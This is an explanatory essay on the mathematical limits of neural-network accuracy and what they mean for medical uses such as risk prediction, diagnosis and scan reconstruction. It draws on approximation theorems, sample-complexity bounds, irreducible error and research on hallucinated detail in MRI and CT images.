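# Why neural networks carry no guarantee of accuracy, and what that means for their use in medicine

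## What it means to call a learned model an approximator

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by making repeated small corrections until the program's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. Hospitals and researchers use such programs to reconstruct scans, estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, pick out suspicious X-rays and draft clinical notes. The term "learned model" also covers older statistical methods that fit their numbers to data.

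Nobody can write down a formula that relates the pixels of a chest X-ray to the presence of pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays stands in for that unknown relation. Mathematically, the network is an approximator, meaning a function built to come close to a target function but not guaranteed to match it at any given input.

1. Training fits a neural network to come close to a target on a set of examples.
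2. Closeness on the examples does not bound the error on a new patient.
3. Some medical uses need such a bound.
4. Those uses therefore need something beyond the model itself.

Premise 1 describes a method, and nobody disputes it. Premise 2 holds for a single patient but needs a qualification about averages. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, because doctors already rely on trials to prescribe drugs whose workings nobody can fully explain.

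### How training works

A network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray, for example, receives the brightness of each pixel as a number. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. The last unit produces a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as a probability. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

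The developers then assemble a training set: many X-rays, each with a label recording whether the patient had pneumonia. They also choose a loss function, which turns the gap between output and label into a number. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, list a common choice under the name cross-entropy. If the network gives probability *p* to a patient who has the disease, the loss is −ln *p*; for a patient without it, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*). A sick patient with an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, and a sick patient with an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training tries to make the average small:

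L(w) = (1/n) × [loss for patient 1 + loss for patient 2 + … + loss for patient n]

Here *w* stands for all the weights and *n* for the number of training patients. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

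L is an average over the patients in the training set, so a network can reach a low value while remaining badly wrong about a few unusual patients. L also doesn't measure error on anyone outside that set, and a good fit to the training data can even be meaningless. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical and statistical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives the extreme case of a deep network trained on pure noise, which fits its training sample very well and then fails on all new data.

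Developers guard against this with a test set, a group of patients whom they keep out of training and use only to measure the finished model. This step does yield a guarantee. If the test patients and the future patients are random draws from the same population, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be:

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

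With 1,000 test patients, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. This bound holds whatever happens inside the network.

That guarantee qualifies premise 2, but it has firm limits. It applies to accuracy over the whole population, so a network with 95% accuracy is wrong about one patient in 20, and the figure can't be used to tell which one. The guarantee also holds only if the developers leave the test set alone until the end. Grote and colleagues point out that reusing the test data to choose a better model invalidates the guarantee, because the choice favours models that happened to do well on those patients. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, when the model is used on a population unlike the one that supplied the data.

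A doctor seeing one patient can rarely tell which side of that last limit the patient is on. *Uniqueness of Medical Data Mining* (2019) observes that a model's result is probably correct if the training data included similar cases, then asks how the physician is supposed to know whether it did. *Learning Machine Learning*, an explanatory column for computing professionals in Communications of the ACM, says we cannot know that a network's response to a new input will not cause a disaster; we can only experiment with new inputs and build trust slowly. That seems right for a single input, but it is too bleak about networks in general, because experiments on a proper sample can soundly establish how accurate the network is on average.

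### The contrast with a proved algorithm

Much ordinary software rests on a stronger assurance. For example, a program can sort a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each into its proper place among those already handled. After one number, the handled part is in order. If the handled part is in order after *k* numbers, inserting the next one in its proper place keeps it in order. By induction, the whole list ends up sorted, whatever numbers it contains and however long it is. The proof covers even lists that nobody has tried, so the worst-case error is zero.

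*The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that all software that matters should be demonstrably correct in any situation that might arise, and that a trustworthy program warns its users when they apply it outside its domain. Learning algorithms fall short of this standard because they are heuristics, rules that usually work but may fail in unusual situations.

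The standard is hard to apply to diagnosis. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as a correct output, such as "in ascending order" for a sorting program, and no such statement defines "has pneumonia" in terms of pixels. The guarantee was also missing from medicine before neural networks. *Why radiology must take care when it comes to AI*, an AuntMinnieEurope opinion piece hostile to the technology, quotes a passage saying that clinical algorithms, the flow charts doctors use, also "do not carry the guarantees of correctness" found in mathematics. But a reader can follow a flow chart's branches and see where a case fits badly, which nobody can do with a network's millions of weights.

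An ordinary classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several categories, also gives no signal when a case fits badly. It computes a score for every category on its list and returns the highest-scoring one. A chest X-ray classifier with the categories "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will return one of them even for a photograph of a cat. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, say that such networks are built to produce a "best-effort result" and mostly have no default "don't know" output.

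They also tried to add a "don't know" answer. They ran two differently configured networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and accepted an answer only when both agreed. Alone, the networks misread 0.42% and 0.39% of the images. They disagreed on 0.30%, which a person could then examine, and agreed on the wrong digit in 0.24%. The method caught some errors, but it accepted more than half of either network's mistakes because the other network had made the same ones. Handwritten digits are about the easiest material in the field, and two networks trained on the same images are likely to share mistakes on harder material too.

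### What medical models approximate

In scan reconstruction, a network turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture. The target is the patient's actual anatomy, and errors either add structures the patient does not have or omit real ones.

Risk scores and image classifiers take a patient's records, test results or images and return a probability or a label. The target is a fact about the patient, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a heart attack will occur within ten years. Two patients with identical data can have different outcomes, so even the best possible rule would sometimes be wrong.

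Language models produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the words so far. They summarise notes, draft letters and answer medical questions. The correct output for these tasks is much less definite than a diagnosis. Denning (2025) explains in *Forecasting* that models are usually validated by comparing their outputs with recorded correct ones, but nobody has a precise definition of the correct output for a conversation or a summary. Developers can still check particular facts within an answer, so validation is hardest for open-ended tasks.

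### How researchers measure accuracy

Two numbers are standard for models that return a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model marks as positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it marks as negative. Both measure how often the model is right when disease status is already known, but a doctor starts with the model's result and has to judge from it whether the patient has the disease.

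Suppose a health service uses a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity to screen 100,000 people for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 people with a positive result, only 99, or about 9%, are ill. This percentage is called the positive predictive value. Most of the positive results are false even though the model performed as advertised, because 1% of the healthy people outnumber all the sick. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 92% of positive results true. A model's accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the disease is among the patients tested.

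Many models return a probability, and the user picks a threshold above which to act. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the probabilities rank patients, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration measures how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

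A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a regression model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women scheduled for surgery. Its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then appear to be in danger.

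At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and 316 as low-risk, of whom 20 had cancer. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% and its specificity 64%.

### Useful predictions and dependable predictions

A prediction is useful if it improves decisions on average over many patients. A prediction is dependable if someone can correctly state in advance how large its error could be in the situation at hand. These are working definitions, though each is similar to one in the literature.

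Net benefit measures a model's usefulness. It credits the model for each true positive and subtracts a penalty for each false positive, and the risk threshold for acting sets the size of that penalty. Acting at a 10% risk implies accepting nine needless operations to treat one cancer, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of the credit for a true positive. For ADNEX, the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or about 0.44. Performing the more extensive cancer operation on all 894 women would score 0.43, and performing it on none would score 0, so ADNEX is useful at this threshold by a modest margin. A high AUC alone would not have shown this, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn that models with good discrimination or good calibration can still harm patients once doctors act on them.

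Dependability is an established term in engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define it as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A dependable system can still fail, but by their test its failures should be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of computer chips. Manufacturers run chips at increasing clock speeds to find where errors begin, then warn against higher speeds in the specification, so users know under what conditions a chip can fail.

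A prediction can be useful without being dependable. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much a patient's estimated risk varies between models that perform well. They combined 33 ways of building a model for ovarian cancer with six ways of handling the data and three source hospitals, and trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 different samples. All 59,400 models then estimated the risk for the same 100 women. The models performed well as a group, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But the middle 95% of the estimates for each woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.99 for one woman. The models behind these figures were each trained on 10,000 synthetic patients, so small samples don't explain the spread.

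The 59,400 models were regressions and decision-tree methods, not neural networks, and the spread across them does not measure the error of any one model. Still, two estimates that differ by 0.39 cannot both be close to the frequency of cancer among women like the patient. A clinic normally has just one model, so it doesn't know what the others would have estimated.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit across the population is enough to justify a decision strategy based on a model, even when another equally good model would advise the same woman differently. They therefore do not conclude that doctors should distrust such models. This directly challenges premise 3, and for many uses the challenge succeeds. A health service choosing between referral policies, for example, needs to know which produces better results overall. But they add that predictions should inform care and never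 dictate it, so care already relies on something beyond the model, namely a clinician who weighs the estimate against everything else.

### Which uses can tolerate an undependable prediction

What happens after a wrong output matters most. If a program sorts a radiologist's worklist so that suspicious scans come first, the radiologist still reads every scan, and an error usually causes only a delay. That delay can be serious, as when a scan showing a bleed in the brain is put at the bottom of a long list, so even this use can tolerate only so much error. If a program suggests a diagnosis for the doctor to check, a wrong suggestion wastes only some time, provided the doctor does check it.

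Geneticists have turned this kind of tolerance into a rule. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework laboratories use to decide whether a genetic variant causes disease. A computational prediction counts only as supporting evidence, whereas strong evidence about a variant's function requires a validated laboratory experiment. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar approach for clinical software generally. A system would begin by raising alerts, then make recommendations that a person reviews, and act directly only in narrowly defined cases after evidence of safe behaviour has accumulated. This is a design proposal, mostly by people at a health technology company, and it does not settle how much evidence each step should require.

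When no one reviews a dose before it is given, the worst-case error matters. For example, a program might set 999 of every 1,000 insulin doses within one unit of the correct amount and the remaining one 50 units too high. The average error would be at most 1.05 units, but the patient given the excessive dose may die. Neither the training loss nor the average accuracy on a test set limits the worst-case error.

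The same is true of a negative result that ends an investigation, because no later step can catch the mistake. The women in the ADNEX data were all already due for surgery, which revealed 20 cancers among the 316 women rated low-risk. If doctors had relied on that rating to send those women home without further tests, about one in 16 would have left with an undetected cancer.

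## What the mathematics of approximation guarantees and what it does not

An insulin dose that nobody reviews calls for a limit on the worst-case error, and the best-known theorem about neural networks seems to supply one. George Cybenko proved an early version of this universal approximation theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik widened it in 1991. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, give a general form, which amounts to this:

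For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a neural network N such that |N(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the region.

A function is continuous if its output never jumps as the input changes gradually. The theorem holds for networks whose units apply any continuous function that is not a polynomial. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

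Because the theorem's guarantee holds at every point, it covers the worst case. But the network is chosen after the target and the tolerance, so a different target or a smaller tolerance may need a different and much larger network. The theorem sets no limit on the network's size, and it does not cover examples or training.

Suppose the target is x² for x between 0 and 1. A network with one layer of ReLU units can produce any connected line made of straight segments, because each unit adds one bend. Ten equal segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on stay within 0.0025 of it everywhere, and twenty stay within about 0.0006. Anyone who builds this network uses the formula for x² both to place the joints on the curve and to show that the curve stays close to the segments between them. Nobody has such a formula for pneumonia, so a network for diagnosing it has to be built from measured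 examples. If we had only eleven measured values in the example above, the ten segments would still pass through every measurement, but the true curve could have a sharp peak between 0.3 and 0.4.

Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, but that alone is no reason to trust a polynomial fitted to patient records.

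### Four parts of a model's error

A trained model's error has several parts, and the universal approximation theorem concerns only one of them. In an invented example, a network predicts whether patients will recover and is wrong about 18% of them. Comparing it with three better predictors shows where the error comes from.

| Predictor | Error rate | What the difference from the row above measures |
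|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule, given the recorded data | 10% | Irreducible error: the whole 10 points |
| Best network of the chosen size and layout | 12% | Approximation error: 2 points |
| Network with the lowest loss on the training set | 17% | Estimation error: 5 points |
| Network that training actually produced | 18% | Optimisation error: 1 point |

Approximation error arises because networks of the chosen size cannot represent the best rule exactly. Estimation error arises because a finite training set represents the population imperfectly. Optimisation error arises because training may stop before reaching the lowest loss. Optimisation error can be negative, because a network sometimes does better on new patients when its training stops early.

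The theorem guarantees only that a larger network can bring the approximation error close to zero. In the example, the total error would still be 16% if the other parts stayed the same. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) splits the error into just two parts, approximation error and generalisation error, the second of which corresponds to the estimation error here. All of these parts refer to a single population, so the table leaves out the further error from distribution shift.

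### How many samples a worst-case guarantee needs

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) studies how well any algorithm can recover a target from samples. Its conditions are more favorable than any in medicine, because the algorithm may choose which points to sample, every sample gives the exact value of the target, and computing time is unlimited.

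The target has d inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The only other information is that, for every n, some network with at most n non-zero weights comes within n^(−α) of the target everywhere. A large α means that even small networks can approximate the target very closely.

One would hope that a large α also makes the target easy to learn. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that it does not. If the networks may have three or more layers, the worst-case error that an algorithm can guarantee from m samples shrinks no faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. To guarantee a worst-case error of ε, an algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10:

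(1/0.1)^10 = 10^10

That is ten billion samples, more than the number of people alive, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open, so the true figure could be well above or below this. The growth matters more than the exact figure, because each additional input multiplies the requirement by ten, and even a tiny X-ray image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs. If the number of layers is unlimited, the guaranteed error does not shrink as any fixed power of the number of samples. Penalising large weights, a common way to steady training, does not remove the problem.

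A simplified example shows where the number comes from. Dividing the range of each of the ten inputs into ten intervals splits the space of possible inputs into ten billion cells. A small network can represent a function that is zero except for a narrow spike inside one cell. If there are fewer samples than cells, at least one cell contains no sample, and no one can tell from the data whether it contains a spike. In a hospital, a spike would correspond to a rare combination of findings that changes the right answer for a few patients.

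The same spike hardly affects the average error, because it occupies one ten-billionth of the space. Grohs and Voigtlaender also studied the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. For large α, an algorithm exists for which this error is guaranteed to shrink almost as fast as 1/√m as the number of samples m grows, regardless of the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes about 100 samples. The proof does not show that such an algorithm would run in a reasonable time.

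Grohs and colleagues tightened these limits in 2025. Their error measure has a parameter p, where p = 1 gives the plain average, p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error, and larger values give more weight to the biggest errors. They showed that with m samples and d inputs, the guaranteed error can shrink no faster than about m^(−(1/p + 1/d)), whereas the earlier exponent was roughly 1/p + 1. With p = 2 and 100 inputs, the exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.51. For an error of 0.01, again ignoring constants, the minimum rises from about 20 samples to about 8,000.

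They also cover neural operators, networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the starting state and later state of a fluid. For these, no algorithm can guarantee that the worst-case error shrinks as any fixed power of the number of samples. They conclude that this is due to the limited information in the samples, since the networks can represent the target.

### Networks that exist but that training does not find

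Even plentiful data do not ensure that training finds a good network. A good network is stable, meaning that a tiny change to its input does not change its answer. Bastounis and colleagues proved that for many yes-or-no problems an accurate and stable network exists, but that training with a network layout fixed in advance cannot find one once there are enough examples. Any network with that layout that classifies all the examples correctly will give wrong answers after a tiny change to some of them.

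The proof uses a target that switches between "yes" and "no" faster and faster as one input approaches zero. In the examples, a second input is zero for the "no" cases and very slightly above zero for the "yes" cases, so a small network can get every example right from the second input alone. But a tiny change to that input can erase this difference, and the network has too few units to represent the switching. A stable network needs enough units to represent every switch in the data, so its size has to grow with the number of examples.

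More data of the same kind does not help and can make the problem worse. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training set, does not help either, because the theorem covers every network with the fixed layout, regardless of how developers produced it.

The theorem has a condition that limits its relevance to medicine. The number of examples must exceed a constant multiplied by the following quantity, in which each width is the number of units in one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output):

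[(width of layer 1 + 1) × (width of layer 2 + 1) × …]^1.5

For two hidden layers of 100 units this is about one million, and for three it is about one billion. Many medical networks have dozens of layers, so the theorem does not establish that any of them is unstable. The evidence for instability comes from experiments, including some on scan reconstruction. A developer with more data can also choose a larger network. The theorem then no longer rules out a stable network, but it does not show how to train one.

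Bastounis and colleagues also proved that, for some problems, a network with the lowest possible loss on the training set exists, but every algorithm for computing it, including those that make random choices, fails about half the time or more on some training sets. The difficulty arises because computers often have to work with approximations of numbers. For example, a computer cannot store 1/3 exactly in binary. In the theorem, the algorithm can read more digits of its data whenever needed, but it never has all of them.

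Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, found a similar barrier in recovering an image from fewer measurements than it has unknown values, the kind of problem that arises with scanners. For any whole number K above 2, they constructed problems for which a highly accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. It can reach K − 2 digits with very little data.

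The barrier would hardly matter to a radiologist if K = 6, because four correct digits are easy to obtain, but if K = 3, only one is. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* reports a numerical test that agreed with the theorem. In three versions of the problem, one type of network had errors of about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, each time one digit short of the target.

### Why real problems can be easier

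These theorems are worst-case results, each of which depends on the hardest targets in a very large class, so none of them shows that a particular medical network performs badly. Grohs and Voigtlaender limit their conclusion to cases where the only thing known about the target is that networks approximate it well. In those cases, they conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where high worst-case accuracy is necessary.

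Doctors usually know more than that. For example, moving an X-ray image a few millimetres to the left does not change the diagnosis, and a tiny rise in blood pressure rarely turns a low risk into a high one. Such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a target with ten inputs is known to be smooth enough to have ten bounded derivatives, a classical result that Grohs and Voigtlaender cite implies that the number of samples needed for a worst-case error of ε grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε^10, although the constant can still be very large.

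The barriers to computing a network also depend on the assumptions. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) proved in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that no algorithm can learn every network exactly when inputs and weights can be any real numbers. They also proved that an algorithm can avoid this barrier to some extent if we accept a slightly inexact network, and that the barrier does not arise when the data and weights take only separate, rounded values. A digital X-ray consists of such values, because each pixel is a whole number. But they warn that no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original quantities.

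So there is good reason to think that medical problems are easier than the worst cases, but this gives a guarantee only if someone can state the helpful structure precisely and check that the target has it. This is partly possible in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The physics of the scanner determines how the image produces the measurements, and Colbrook and colleagues describe an algorithm that provably computes accurate and stable networks when the image and measurements meet certain conditions. Nobody can write down comparable conditions for the relation between an X-ray and pneumonia. A network may detect pneumonia well because that relation has a convenient structure, but its users cannot bound the error without a description of the structure.

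### Bounds on the average error

For a health service choosing between referral policies, a limit on the average error can be enough, and learning theory provides such limits. They are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, after an idea Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC bound guarantees that the average error stays within a stated margin ("approximately") for all but a small share of the training sets that could have been drawn by chance ("probably").

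A simple bound of this kind extends Hoeffding's inequality from the test set to the training set. A developer cannot apply the inequality there directly, because training selected the network for doing well on those very patients. The solution is to apply it to every network that training could have produced and add up the chances of being misled. If there are H possible networks and n training patients, then:

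P(at least one network's error rate is off by t or more) ≤ 2H × e^(−2nt²)

Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network's true error rate is within the following distance of its error rate on the training set:

√[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

This guarantee holds for any population and any training method, and it needs no separate test patients, but it is useless when H is too large for the number of training patients. A network with one million weights, each taking up 32 bits of memory, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 100,000 training patients, the bound allows the two error rates to differ by about 10.5, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would take about 4.4 billion patients. A separate test set achieves the same margin with 1,000 patients, because the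 developer has already settled on one network and H is 1.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training set. Some researchers have obtained tighter bounds, which are informative for some networks, by measuring how simple the trained network is, for instance how far they can compress it without changing its answers. Even a tight PAC bound, like a test-set result, would cover only the average error in the population that supplied the data.

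### Errors that no model can remove

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 80 of them recover. A rule that uses only the record cannot distinguish between them. The best it can do is predict recovery for all 100, which is wrong for 20 of them. A larger network or longer training cannot reduce that number. Predicting recovery for a random 80% of the patients would be worse, with 32 errors on average.

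In *The Art of Misclassification*, Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) study this limit in terms of overlapping classes. In one example, each case has a single measurement x between 0 and 1, and it belongs to the first class with probability x. The best rule chooses the first class whenever x is above 0.5, and it is right 75% of the time. When they trained networks on this problem, a six-layer network did worse than a three-layer one, even with a lot of data. The larger network could represent more functions, but this only gave it more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

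In that example the limit on accuracy is known because the researchers chose the probabilities themselves. For real data they estimate it by measuring how mixed the classes are among the cases nearest to each case. The estimate depends on the size of these neighbourhoods. Perfect accuracy appears possible if they are so small that each case has no neighbours, and the estimate falls to the share of the most common class if they are too large. On several real datasets, trained models were more accurate than the estimated limit, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. Irreducible error exists wherever identical records lead to different outcomes, but its size for a given disease is hard to establish.

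Carlos Gershenson, a complexity researcher at Binghamton University who worked on the study, applied the argument to prescribing in a December 2025 article in The Conversation, *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate*. He wrote it in response to a bill in the US House of Representatives that would allow AI systems to prescribe drugs on their own.

Gershenson's group tried to predict which students would graduate on time, using data on more than half a million Mexican university students, and the best algorithms were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, yet some finished on time and others did not. He argues that medical data overlap in the same way, because different diseases share symptoms and one disease can cause different symptoms in different people. He concludes that it is too early for AI to prescribe without human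 oversight, and that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake.

The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion about supervision does not follow from it. Overlap limits every predictor that uses the same record, including a doctor. A doctor who sees only the records of those 100 patients will also be wrong about at least 20 of them. Gershenson acknowledges that humans make errors, but he does not address that overlap sets the same minimum error rate for them.

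The limit on accuracy also depends on what the record contains. Suppose a new blood test divides the 100 patients into a group of 70, of whom 68 recover, and a group of 30, of whom 12 recover. Predicting recovery only for the first group gives 2 errors in that group and 12 in the other, so the minimum number of errors falls from 20 to 14. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* that bigger models and more data of the same kind can bring predictions up to the limit, while new kinds of measurement can raise it. They caution that raising it may be expensive. In weather forecasting, sensors with ten times the resolution would extend forecasts by only three to five days.

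A prescription can be right even when the forecast behind it is wrong. If a drug with few side effects raises the recovery rate among patients with identical records from 50% to 80%, a doctor should give it to all of them, even though 20% will not recover. To decide whether a program may prescribe alone, a regulator needs to know how often its choices harm patients and how that compares with doctors' choices, and can't infer either from the fact that some error is irreducible.

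Gershenson has other reasons for caution, including that nobody knows whether the software developer, the pharmacy or someone else would be responsible if an AI system's misdiagnosis hurt a patient. That is a reasonable objection to autonomous prescribing even if the system makes fewer errors than doctors do. The argument from overlap supports supervision only where the doctor has information that the model lacks. A doctor who examines the patient often has such information, but one who approves prescriptions from the same record the model used may not.

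## Invented and missing detail in scans rebuilt by neural networks

When a neural network rebuilds a scan, it works from the scanner's raw measurements, but the radiologist usually sees only the finished image. If the network has added a structure or left one out, the image may still look normal.

Hospitals accept this arrangement mainly because it makes scans faster. An MRI scanner records, line by line, numbers that describe how strongly coarse and fine patterns of brightness run through the image. Skipping lines shortens the scan, which also gives the patient less time to move and blur the picture. Computed tomography (CT) builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles, so using fewer angles or weaker X-rays lowers the radiation dose. In both cases the scanner collects less information than a full image needs, and the reconstruction method has to supply the rest.

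### Many images fit the same measurements

Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. The scanner turns the patient's anatomy x into measurements y:

y = f(x) + noise

The function f describes the physics of the scanner, which engineers know well. Reconstruction means working back from the measurements y to the image x. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the measurements equally well.

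The smallest example has two pixels and a scanner that measures only their sum. Suppose the sum is 5. The image could be (5, 0), with a bright spot on the left, or (0, 5), with a bright spot on the right. The distance between these two images is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07. Any single answer a method gives is at least half that distance, about 3.5, from one of them. The answer (2.5, 2.5) is exactly that far from both, but it shows an even grey with no spot.

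A network fills the gap with what was common in its training images. If 90 of 100 training patients had the spot on the left, a network trained to minimise the average squared error would output (4.5, 0.5). If the developers also train it to produce realistic images, it may output (5, 0) every time. That is exactly right for 90 patients, but for the other ten the image shows a false spot on the left and omits the real one on the right.

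In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Cohen, Rivlin and Freedman describe a trade-off between the perceptual quality of restored images and uncertainty. They find that higher perceptual quality comes with more hallucinations, meaning false details that look real.

Older methods also fill in what the scan did not measure. Total variation, for example, steers the image toward large even areas with few edges. It does this by a rule that a person wrote, whereas a network relies on patterns learned from other people's scans, and neither adds information about the patient being scanned.

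### Accuracy and stability

The kernel of f is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurements the same. For the two-pixel scanner, adding 1 to one pixel and subtracting 1 from the other is such a change. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traced hallucinations to the kernel.

Let x be a patient's true image and d a detail in the kernel, say a small cyst. Then f(x + d) = f(x), so the measurements are the same with or without the cyst. A method that rebuilds one of these images perfectly must therefore get the other wrong, either by inventing a cyst or by missing one.

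Most real details leave at least a faint trace in the measurements. We can model this by giving the two-pixel scanner a second sensor that records one hundredth of the left pixel's brightness. It reads 0.05 for (5, 0) and 0 for (0, 5). A method can now tell the two patients apart, but only by turning a difference of 0.05 in the reading into a difference of 7.07 in the image, a magnification of about 141. A stray disturbance of 0.05 in that reading would then move the spot from one side to the other. A method that ignores the second sensor is unaffected by such disturbances but gets one of the two patients wrong.

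The peer-reviewed version of *The Troublesome Kernel* proves results of this kind for reconstruction methods in general, whether or not they use networks. It also shows that the best compromise between accuracy and stability is generally hard to find, and that standard training may encourage hallucinations. One would expect hallucinations from a loss function that rewards a network for reproducing details the measurements do not determine.

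Another of its theorems states that hallucinations and instabilities, if they occur, are not rare events. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) explain in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that "not rare" here means only that the probability is above zero, so one scan in ten and one in a million would both qualify.

### When a false detail has to appear

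In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) worked out when a false detail is unavoidable and how large it can be. They start with the feasible set, which contains all the realistic images that could have produced the measurements y, allowing for noise up to some level ε. The set's diameter D is the distance between its two most different images. In the two-pixel example, D is 7.07.

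Suppose a method returns one image that meets two conditions. The image looks realistic, and it is consistent, which means that putting it through the scanner's physics gives back the measured values to within the noise. Such an image is itself a member of the feasible set. No member can be closer than D/2 to both of the two extremes, and no two members are further apart than D, so:

D/2 ≤ largest possible error for measurements y ≤ D

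The largest possible error here means the largest among all patients who could have produced y. For at least one of them, the image contains a false detail, or lacks a true one, of size D/2 or more. Nobody can tell from the measurements whether this is true of the patient in the scanner.

The upper limit holds only if the image meets both conditions, but the lower limit holds for any single image, realistic or not, so a better network cannot get below it. The only way to lower that limit is to shrink D by measuring more or reducing the noise, much as a new blood test lowered the minimum number of errors for patients with identical records.

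Consistency also provides some protection. The measurements of the true image and the network's image both lie within ε of y, so they differ by at most 2ε. Any false detail in a consistent image must therefore have little effect on the measurements. A hospital with access to the raw measurements could check every patient's image for consistency without knowing the true anatomy. This would expose any invented structure that changes the measurements by more than 2ε, but it could miss structures with a smaller effect.

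A method can avoid presenting a false detail as fact by returning either a blurred, unrealistic compromise like (2.5, 2.5), which is still about 3.5 away from both possible images, or several images that show the range of possibilities. Iagaru and colleagues prove that even a stable method, one whose output barely changes with the noise, must produce false details. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, therefore does not by itself prevent them.

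One experiment illustrated the role of noise with small images of handwritten digits, which networks had to restore from coarser versions. Three networks of the same design were trained at different noise levels, and the first 100 results from each were inspected. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had identical coarse versions, and the network produced no hallucinations. Hallucinations appeared when noise was added, and they became more frequent and more severe as the noise increased. In one case, a network restored a 4 as a clean, convincing 9.

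### Estimating the error without a true image

Iagaru and colleagues estimate D from a library of existing images, so they don't need to know the patient's true anatomy. A program applies f to every image in the library and keeps those whose simulated measurements match the patient's to within the noise. The largest distance between any two of these images is the estimate of D. For example, if the program keeps three images and the distances between them are 3, 5 and 7, the estimate is 7, and any method's error could be 3.5 or more. In practice, they measure the distance only within a small region, because an average over the whole image would hide a change the size of a lesion.

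As the library grows, the estimate approaches the true D from below, so it can show that a large error is possible but cannot rule one out. For example, if no one in the library has a certain rare tumour, the program cannot detect that the tumour would fit the measurements.

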